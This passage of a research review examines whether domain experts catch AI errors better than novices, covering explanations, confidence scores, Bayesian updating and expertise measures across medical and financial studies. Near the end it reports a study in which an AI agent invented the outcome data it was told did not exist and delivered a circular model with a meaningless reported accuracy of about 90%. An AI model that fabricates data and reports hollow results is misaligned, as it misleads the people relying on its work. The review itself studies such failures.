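These results favour the narrower conclusion that experts gain little from explanations they can't test. The people who caught more errors had explanations that pointed them to evidence they could check, which could contradict the AI. A worker could compare a marked spot with a faultless board, and a birdwatcher could see that the pictures showed a different warbler.

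An explanation can contradict the AI's answer only if it is designed to allow that. The similar images and written reasoning in Xu and colleagues' study were made to fit the AI's label, so they could not easily give even an expert doctor a reason to reject it. The heatmaps in Pesapane and colleagues' mammogram experiment may have helped radiologists because they still reflected the AI's original reading, not the altered one.

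Explanations of the same answer can also expose a problem when they conflict. *AI Knows Best?* reports earlier findings that people are more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflict. However, the Australian intensive care staff who saw two conflicting lists of factors were not much troubled by them, so people may not act on a conflict even when they can see it.

Explanations also differ in how much work they take to check. An inspector can test a mark on a circuit board in seconds, but a radiologist shown a highlighted shadow on an X-ray still has to do most of the diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning falls in between. A radiologist can quickly confirm that a scan shows growths in the liver, but judging whether the findings add up to melanoma takes the same expertise as making the diagnosis.

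Marks on circuit boards helped non-experts almost as much as they helped factory workers, but mismatched pictures helped only people who could recognise the birds. Experts should therefore have the greatest advantage when checking an explanation is quick with the right knowledge and impossible without it.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments varied expertise and format together while keeping the cases and the AI's errors the same. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format for radiologists, but GPT-4's answers changed with the format. Senoner and colleagues kept the answers fixed and included non-experts, but they tested only one kind of explanation, on a task that needs little specialist knowledge. Morrison and colleagues varied expertise and the match between explanation and answer, but everyone received an explanation.

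A decisive experiment would start with a fixed set of AI answers, including both false alarms and missed findings, and present them in three formats. The first would give the answer alone, the second would add an explanation written to support it, and the third would direct people to evidence that might contradict it. Task experts, non-task experts and novices would judge the same cases and record a first judgment. Faults in the explanations would have to occur as often as they do in a real system, because people can learn to ignore a warning that appears at random. The task would also have to be easy enough for novices to be right fairly often on their own, or nobody could tell whether they had resisted an error.

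Testing whether a format helps experts catch AI errors more than it helps novices would take far more wrong answers than most studies use. Suppose people catch about half of the AI's errors, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that one format improves experts' catch rate by 10 percentage points more than novices'. If each participant saw 10 wrong answers in each of two formats, the study would need roughly 80 experts and 80 novices, and more if individuals varied in how they responded to a format. If the AI were right 80% of the time, each person would have to review 100 cases. Spitzer and colleagues' main result on errors comes from 23 radiologists who each saw four wrong diagnoses.

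If experts caught more errors with the evidence that could contradict the AI, but no more with the supporting explanation than with the answer alone, the problem would be the usual explanations. If novices gained just as much, that would mean a good check can substitute for some expertise. If experts did worse with each explanation than with the answer alone, that would be a full expertise reversal, which no experiment with AI advice has yet shown.

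## Whether experts and novices use confidence scores differently

A confidence score comes without reasons, so a person can't check it the way a factory worker can check a spot that an AI has marked on a circuit board. She can only decide how much the score should change her mind. That depends on what she already knows, so an expert and a novice can both use the same score correctly and reach different answers.

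### Combining a score with one's own judgment

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3, and a probability of 30% is odds of about 0.43. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief after new evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = own odds × strength of the AI's evidence

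A confidence score's strength as evidence is how many times as often the AI gives that score when the disease is present as when it is absent. Suppose a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is a 30% chance of pneumonia. The AI then gives a score that is nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. Her odds should rise ninefold, from 0.43 to 3.86, a probability of about 79%.

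A doctor who discounts the AI moves only part of the way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the discount becomes a weight *w* on the AI's evidence:

log(new odds) = log(own odds) + *w* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

If *w* is 1, she follows the rule. If it is 0.5, she multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9, and ends up at about 56%. (This *w* is not the weight of advice.)

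The screen doesn't show the strength of the AI's evidence, so the doctor has to work it out by comparing the score with how common the disease is. If 10% of the patients who have this kind of X-ray have pneumonia, a calibrated score of 50% raises the odds from 0.11 to 1, a factor of 9. A doctor whose own estimate is 30% should therefore raise it to 79% when she sees that score. The result is higher than either figure because she and the AI have each found a separate reason to think that this patient is more likely than average to be ill. Averaging the two figures would give 40%.

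A lay user who can see nothing in the X-ray should start from 10% and adopt the AI's 50% outright if the score is calibrated. Deferring to a badly calibrated score is a mistake, and according to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), many machine-learning models, particularly deep-learning models, are badly calibrated.

### Radiologists with and without the AI's probabilities

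Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists follow the rule. They recruited 180 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used the X-rays of 324 past patients. For each X-ray, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely various conditions were and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that gives a probability for each condition. The researchers left out heatmaps because they needed numbers to calculate what the rule required.

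Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Some radiologists read each X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI.

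The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved significantly towards the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident, with a probability near 0 or 100%, and fell when it was uncertain. It also rose on cases where the radiologists were unsure and fell on cases where they were sure. These gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the patient's history did improve their accuracy.

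Extra information can't make people who follow the rule less accurate on average, so the losses need explaining. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists might have departed from the rule. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own and mistakenly treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs. There was little sign that they gave their own evidence the wrong weight. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same two errors in a revision of the paper dated August 2026.

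Results from *Calibrating Reliance* also suggest that doctors underweight AI advice. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, the medical professionals in its six simulations kept that diagnosis 72% of the time. The figure was 56% for orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays and 87% for radiologists reading knee scans. The simulations did not test confidence scores, though, and keeping one's first diagnosis is sometimes correct.

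### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray often react to the same shadow. If the shadow has already raised the radiologist's estimate to 30%, a high score from the AI partly reflects evidence she has already counted. The score alone may multiply the odds by 9, but after she has accounted for the shadow, it might multiply them by only 2. The table shows what her estimate should be after she sees the score and what it becomes if she treats the score as separate evidence.

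| A doctor who starts at 30% | The AI's evidence is separate | The AI reacted mostly to the same shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct new estimate | 79% | 46% |
| Half weight, treated as separate | 56% | 56% |
| Full weight, treated as separate | 79% | 79% |

If the doctor only underweights the AI, her estimate lands between her first opinion and the correct estimate, so she still gains from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Double counting can move her past the correct estimate. If the AI reacted only to the shadow she had already considered, she should stay at 30%, and moving to 56% would leave her worse off than if she had never seen the score.

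The two errors partly offset each other. In the right-hand column, a doctor who gives the score half weight gets closer to the correct estimate than one who gives it full weight. Training radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap could therefore make some of their estimates worse.

Double counting is mainly a problem for people who can read the image. A lay user has no reading of his own for the AI to repeat, so all of its evidence is new to him. An expert should change her judgment less than a novice in response to the same score, both because her own evidence is stronger and because the AI's evidence may overlap with it.

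Agarwal and colleagues tested only radiologists, so their results don't show whether people with less training make the same errors. They also had no definitive test for most of the conditions, so they treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth.

### Scores that the AI withholds

If showing an uncertain score can do harm, the AI could withhold it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had the same three possible conditions as in the team's earlier experiment with a biased model. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and the clinicians decided which of three treatments to give.

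Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half saw all the AI's scores. For the others, the researchers replaced every wrong score, and a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system, with a message that the AI was leaving the decision to them. The table covers only the conditions whose scores were replaced for this second group.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
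|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed for patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to about its level without AI, but clinicians still missed treatments significantly more often than without AI (p < 0.05). Under the odds rule, a withheld score should not change the clinician's odds. These clinicians seem to have taken a withheld score as evidence against the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the AI might or might not have predicted the disease. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

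This experiment compared how clinicians with different training responded to the same scores. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell by 10 points among the 191 physicians and by 18 points among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. When the AI withheld those scores, physicians were still 8 points below their accuracy without AI, and the other group was 5 points below. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant because the groups were too small. None of the participants were novices, since all of them worked in jobs that involve such patients.

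Experience with AI may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, withholding confidence scores raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 points. Among the 78 who had used one, it raised the rate by 2 points. The experienced users were also older, and more of them were physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* measured expertise only by people's ratings of their own financial skill. Its analysis covered 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice, and the other had an AI that gave none on two of the middle questions. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice.

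| Switched to the AI's choice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people with the highest self-ratings | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on the people who felt expert than on the others (p = 0.016), though the fall among the others was not significant in itself. The AI's abstentions did not reflect uncertainty, because the researchers chose the two questions at random. They told participants, however, that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial. The experiment shows that self-described experts listen more to an adviser that seems selective. Because all the advice was sound, it does not show whether abstention helps them tell good advice from bad. Switching did not always improve a decision, because each question had two equally good answers and the AI recommended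 the other one to anyone who had already picked a good one.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy in similar cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020) is an early study of how people respond to AI confidence scores. According to *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people in the study were more willing to trust the AI when its score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. The scores helped them see when following the AI was risky.

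More recently, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether other information about reliability would serve people better. For *Beyond Predictions*, they recruited 272 American adults online to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, a task they chose because it needs no expert knowledge. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, and others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

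The researchers produced the last of these figures by training a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the main AI would go wrong. Each branch ended in a group of similar people, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about that group. The tree identified the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy on data where guessing would give 50%.

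After 10 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40. The researchers chose these 8 so that the AI's confidence was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The last three columns give the odds of following the AI relative to those of people who saw only its prediction.

| Information shown | Score | AI right | AI wrong and unsure | AI wrong but confident |
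|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| With accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy barely helped, because a constant 80% gives no reason to treat one prediction differently from another. People who saw the AI's confidence, or its accuracy for similar people, did significantly better than people with no AI. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding confidence scores improved performance by 3.5 points, about twice the standard error by a rough calculation. Adding accuracy for similar people improved it by 2.5 points, which could more easily be due to chance.

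Both kinds of information made people follow correct predictions more often. They made people follow wrong predictions less often when the AI's confidence was low, but significantly more often when it was high. These two effects largely offset each other, so neither kind significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions overall.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply the results of what appears to be the same 272-person experiment to physicians, and describe the figure for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results support only a weaker claim. People who saw that figure followed confident errors somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and they followed these errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. No physicians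 took part in the original experiment.

### Scores shown with explanations

Many systems show a confidence score and an explanation together, so researchers have tested whether people respond to the score or the explanation. Cau and Spano (2025, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*) reanalysed decisions about loans or job candidates made by 242 people recruited online. Everyone saw an AI prediction with its confidence. Some also saw the factors behind that prediction, and others saw general rules about how the model worked.

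When the AI was right, the odds that people decided correctly were 2.83 times as high with high confidence scores as with low ones (p < 0.001). The odds were only 1.46 times as high with an explanation of the particular prediction as with the general rules (p = 0.030). The benefit of explaining the particular prediction was about the same at high and low confidence.

When the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of individual predictions made people who don't enjoy demanding thinking less likely to copy the error, and people who do enjoy it more likely to copy it. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041) and was based on 133 decisions. Enjoying demanding thinking is also a personality trait, which someone can have without knowing anything about loans.

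*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people responded more to the AI's certainty than to its explanations. Participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was highly certain (p < 0.001). Their confidence did not depend significantly on whether they also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation (p = 0.652).

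In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people either probabilities for each possible answer or an explanation, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles with a missing panel, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read a language model's explanation. The difference among the experiment's four displays was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

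Explanations helped people more than probabilities did on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who read a language model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% and 27.5% for the other two groups, respectively. This is plausibly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The experiments did not compare experts with novices.

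Another part of the same work gives slight evidence that people use their own confidence roughly as the odds rule requires. Twenty-seven participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

### Confident wrong answers

In the income experiment, confidence scores did the most harm when the AI was wrong but its score was high. Fregosi and colleagues found a similar weakness with 184 members of the public, who solved 20 difficult logic puzzles. After first answering each puzzle, they saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers wrote the AI's answers, half of them correct, and chose the labels.

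People's accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI's right answers were labeled high confidence and its wrong ones low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. High confidence on wrong answers led more people to give up a right answer of their own. Low confidence on right answers had a stronger effect, leading many people to reject the advice. People who had started out wrong usually switched to the AI's right answer if it was labeled high confidence, but usually kept their own if it was labeled low confidence.

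These participants had little knowledge with which to question a misleading label, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. For example, an AI might confidently label a harmless mole as melanoma, with a score that should multiply the odds of melanoma by 9. A lay person who starts at a 50% chance of melanoma should move to 90%, a family doctor who starts at 10% should move to 50%, and a dermatologist who starts at 1% should move to only about 8%. All three would have used the score correctly, but only the dermatologist would end up confident that the AI is wrong.

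A lay person can therefore use the score properly and still make errors. If a calibrated AI gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 10 are wrong, but someone with no other evidence cannot tell which. Their best strategy is to follow all 100. Identifying the mistakes requires information beyond the score, such as knowledge of moles, an earlier photograph or a biopsy.

Practice can help with a different problem, an AI that is regularly overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned to predict whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone, including some for whom low confidence meant the answer was more likely to be right. Jabbour and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people can learn from experience to adjust for such signals. This takes no knowledge of the subject, so novices should be able to do it if they find out which answers were right.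 But they learn only how often answers with a 90% score are right, and they still can't tell which of those answers are wrong.

Experts have an advantage here only if their evidence differs from the AI's. A shadow that misleads the AI may also mislead the radiologist, and her agreement would then make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Patient history is more useful in that case because CheXpert did not have it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, physicians' confidence in their own answers better predicted their accuracy when they read written reasoning, so explanations may also help experts judge the strength of their own evidence.

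Withholding uncertain scores would not solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues could withhold the wrong scores because they already knew the diagnoses, but a real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would still show its confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stop making their two errors, most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, partly because radiologists take longer with the AI's help. The AI would probably receive many of the cases in which it was most confident, and no radiologist would see its mistakes in them.

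## Which kind of expertise, if any, predicts who catches errors

To catch a confident wrong answer, a person needs to know something about the case that the AI lacks or has misread. Few studies measure that knowledge directly. Some group people by years in practice, specialty, score on the task without AI, or whether they know the answer to a particular question. Others, such as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, use how expert people feel. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers seldom measure domain expertise within the task itself.

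These definitions can classify the same person differently. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer scans, a radiologist with 15 years of experience scored higher without AI than one with 26 years, but AI help significantly improved only the more experienced one. The expert therefore gained more if expertise is defined by years, but less if it is defined by score without AI. Two people are too few to settle the question, but larger studies must also choose a definition.

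### Years, specialty and familiarity with AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They used data on 140 radiologists and 15 conditions from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave for a condition and the average given by the experiment's five chest specialists, on a scale from 0 to 100.

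The effect of AI varied considerably among radiologists. After adjustment for chance, average error fell by 0.47 points in the half who gained most and rose by 0.36 in the other half. Yu and colleagues tested whether three traits predicted who benefited, using the 136 radiologists who had completed a survey: more than six years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. None of them did. When the researchers combined the traits, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

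This test could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the two groups could differ by up to about 0.4 points, half the gap between the radiologists who actually gained most and least. But the test included many more radiologists than the experiments that found a benefit from experience, which had 5 to 20.

The size of the AI's error mattered far more than these traits. The table shows how much radiologists' error fell with AI, so negative numbers mean they did worse.

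| Distance between the AI's probability and the correct one | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. On average, radiologists still improved when the AI's probability was moderately too low, but got worse when it was too high by the same amount. The researchers caution against giving these results a psychological explanation, because the AI's errors were real and may have occurred in patients who were unusual in other ways.

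### Benefiting from AI and catching its errors

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones. Yu and colleagues instead compared average benefit over all cases, and large AI errors were rare in their study. The AI's predictions were within 20 points of the correct probability in 176,130 observations and more than 80 points away in only 371. This difference in what the studies measured may explain why their results seem to conflict.

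Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. A veteran gains 1 point of accuracy when the AI is right and loses 10 points when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points. A beginner gains 1.5 points when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.43 points. A study of average benefit would find almost no difference between them, although the beginner loses twice as much accuracy when the AI is wrong. Experience can therefore predict who catches errors even when it doesn't predict who benefits on average.

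Skill clearly matters for a third outcome, how accurate people are when they have the AI. The radiologists who made the smallest errors without AI also made the smallest with it, averaging 8.0 points compared with 14.9 for those who had made the largest. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than seniors with AI (p = 0.005), but only after accounting for the type of scan. This difference doesn't show which group gained more from the AI.

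### Seniority and sepsis prescriptions

Seniority can affect what doctors say about AI without much effect on what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI's recommended doses, and some with the AI's doses plus a simple explanation of which measurements had mattered most.

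The AI's recommendation moved the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and by 85 with an explanation, so the explanation added no influence. Years of experience were unrelated to how closely doctors followed the AI on fluids. On vasopressors, more experienced doctors prescribed slightly closer to the AI's dose (a correlation of 0.086, p = 0.047), but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

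After the experiment, the doctors gave their opinions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors in training | Senior doctors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions | 2.55 | 2.16 | 0.091 |
| Found the explanations useful | 2.22 | 1.97 | 0.296 |
| Would find it useful to see the AI's and other doctors' doses together | 2.98 | 2.39 | 0.003 |

Senior doctors were less enthusiastic on every question, though only the last difference was statistically significant. Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed recommendations that came with explanations. Senior doctors might therefore follow the AI about as much as their colleagues, even if a hospital's survey suggested they would resist it.

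Nagendran and colleagues measured only how much the doses changed. Their experiment can't show who would catch a bad recommendation, because doctors have no agreed right dose for these patients.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

When a right answer exists, the same explanation can help one professional and hurt another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, so the explanation showed training images and marked the similar parts.

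The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the AI's estimate (p = 0.008), and then to 14.3 with the explanation, though this second drop was not significant (p = 0.6). The change with the explanation varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate and four less accurate, with error falling by as much as 7.1 days and rising by as much as 4.6.

Much of this variation probably reflects how willing people were to follow a model that was more accurate than they were. The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days. One clinician agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". For clinicians like these, the explanations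 affected accuracy by changing how often they accepted the model's estimates, and there is little evidence that the explanations helped them spot the wrong ones.

Age, clinical experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict which clinicians improved. With only 10 participants, though, a trait needed a correlation of about 0.63 to reach significance, so the study could detect only very strong predictors. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful afterwards tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 between that rating and the change in error, p = 0.014). The sepsis doctors' ratings had no such relation to their behaviour, so it is unclear how far to trust people's own accounts of what helps them.

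Whether the clinicians count as experts also depends on the definition. Four had at least ten years of experience with fetal ultrasound, and most performed such scans daily. But sonographers estimate gestational age by measuring the head and aren't trained to do it by eye, as the study required. The researchers point out that this task has no experts.

### Why low scorers seem to gain most

Measured skill looks like a better definition of expertise than years of experience or job title, since it concerns the task itself. But skill scores are subject to regression to the mean. A score on a limited number of cases is partly luck. People with unusually low scores have, on average, had bad luck, so they tend to do better next time whatever help they receive.

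Suppose 100 radiologists are equally skilled, and each would be right about 80% of X-rays in the long run. They read 25 X-rays without AI, then another 25 with an AI that has no effect on them at all. Chance alone spreads the first scores by a standard deviation of 8 points. If a researcher divides the radiologists into halves by that first score, the results look roughly like this:

| | Without AI | With a useless AI | Apparent effect |
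|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half | 74% | 80% | +6 points |
| Higher-scoring half | 86% | 80% | −6 points |

The researcher would conclude that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones, even though it affected neither. The same problem could explain why only the radiologist with the lower starting score improved in the lung scan study.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on others. In the example, the researcher would use the first 25 X-rays only to divide the group, then compare a second set read without AI with a third set read with it. Both halves would score about 80% on both sets, and the false effect would disappear. A control group that reads the second set without AI also works. Its low scorers will also rise by 6 points, so only a gain larger than that can be credited to the AI.

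Yu and colleagues found that the link between radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI depended on which cases were used to measure skill. When they calculated skill and benefit from the same cases, each extra point of error without AI was associated with about 0.36 points more improvement with AI (p < 0.001). When they measured each radiologist's skill on other cases, the relation was no longer significant. They also corrected for noise in the skill measure, which makes a real relation look weaker than it is.

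Regression to the mean is a problem only when researchers group people by a score that partly reflects luck. In the insulin study, He and colleagues grouped clinicians by years of experience, so regression to the mean can't explain why juniors gained more than seniors.

### Knowing one's own weaknesses

Skill may still matter in combination with self-knowledge. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) asked participants recruited online to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, and measured their ability on separate images. AI improved performance more for participants with low ability. Among those of equal ability, participants with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more.

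This makes sense because overconfident people give advice too little weight, while people who know they are often wrong take it more readily.

Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, tested whether the result holds for professionals in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. He used the same X-ray data as Yu and colleagues but included all 227 available radiologists. He scored each judgment as right or wrong and measured skill on other cases. When he analyzed skill alone, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more from AI, but the relation just missed significance (p = 0.052). He then added the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less from AI (p = 0.005), and those who judged their own accuracy one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026).

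These effects are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, but they are not robust. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that approximates Yu and colleagues' group, both effects had the same direction but neither was significant. Results from two other measures of self-knowledge were also not significant. Self-knowledge alone did not significantly predict improvement (p = 0.960), so it seems to matter only when comparing radiologists of similar accuracy. Martin also measured overall improvement, so the results don't show whether these radiologists were better at rejecting wrong advice.

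### Knowing the answer to the question

A person can be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered correctly, so the expected score from guessing was 50%. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. The table shows how often their judgments were correct.

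| Shown with the model's answer | "I know the answer immediately" | Might solve it given time | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| An argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

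People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, and people who could not solve the problem did better with any explanation than without one. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern, but a summary did no noticeable harm to people who knew the answer, and the samples are small. The published totals imply that the 80.0% comes from about 35 judgments and the 46.7% from about 60. The figures for full reasoning and for two-sided arguments in the first column could come from as few as 11 and 13 judgments.

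Explanations may have helped people who could not solve a problem, but misled lay people in the skin diagnosis experiments, partly because the lay people had more to lose. The people who could not solve a problem scored no better than guessing when they saw the answer without an explanation. Lay people were right about 70% of the moles on their own, so a persuasive wrong answer could lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

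The type of explanation also mattered. One-sided arguments, the kind that Xu and colleagues' lay participants read, helped the least knowledgeable group least. Across all participants, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but they also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017).

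These participants also knew some school mathematics and science, so explanations may mislead mainly people who know neither the answer nor the subject.

Even familiarity with a single question was self-rated here. People who said they knew the answer immediately still misjudged the model's answer one time in five when it came without an explanation, so some of them were probably mistaken about what they knew.

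### Feeling expert and noticing the flaw

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied people working with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps instead of giving a single answer. They gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented that information from the same variables it then used to make predictions. The resulting model's reported accuracy was about 90%, which was meaningless because the reasoning was circular.

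The researchers identified experts using a survey of people's experience, practice and confidence in data science. The survey picked out all five data scientists, but also two product managers and a software engineer. Both product managers rated themselves higher than four of the five data scientists did, but a study that classified people by job title would have counted them as novices.

Two of the eight experts realised that their model was circular, and none of the 12 novices did. Experts also scored an average of 51% on questions about the work they had just produced, compared with 22% for novices. But three experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise raised the highest level of understanding but not the lowest. The sample is too small to say how often experts would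 catch such a flaw, but the results suggest that people need both the knowledge and enough involvement in the work to use it.

The more involved participants understood their work best but had completed an average of 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the others (p = 0.015). A manager who judged them by finished work would have given low rankings to the people most likely to notice the flaw.

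## Whether the medical findings hold in finance, law and other work

The best evidence that training protects people from wrong AI advice comes from medicine. Much of it concerns radiologists, who sometimes learn from a biopsy or an operation whether they were right. Loan officers and judges get less feedback of this kind. If doctors resist an AI's errors because experience has made them accurate, professionals in fields where experience improves accuracy less should be more likely to accept such errors.

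Researchers studied explanations in finance long before deep learning. They used expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists and can show users which rules they applied.

### Explanations from rule-based systems

Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, gave a working knowledge-based system to 146 insolvency professionals, of whom 64 were partners or managers and 82 were seniors or staff. The researchers call the seniors and staff novices, although they knew far more than a lay user would.

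While people entered information, they could read how the pieces related to one another, and after the system made its recommendation, they could read explanations of the result. Juniors used the explanations during input more, while partners and managers used the explanations of the result more. Juniors also looked up more facts, and the senior group looked up more about procedure. Perhaps juniors wanted to learn what matters in an insolvency, whereas their seniors already knew and wanted to see how the system had reached its answer.

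The more explanations of the result the partners and managers used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. As with the arrows on X-rays, the experts may have been checking the reasoning, or it may only have persuaded them.

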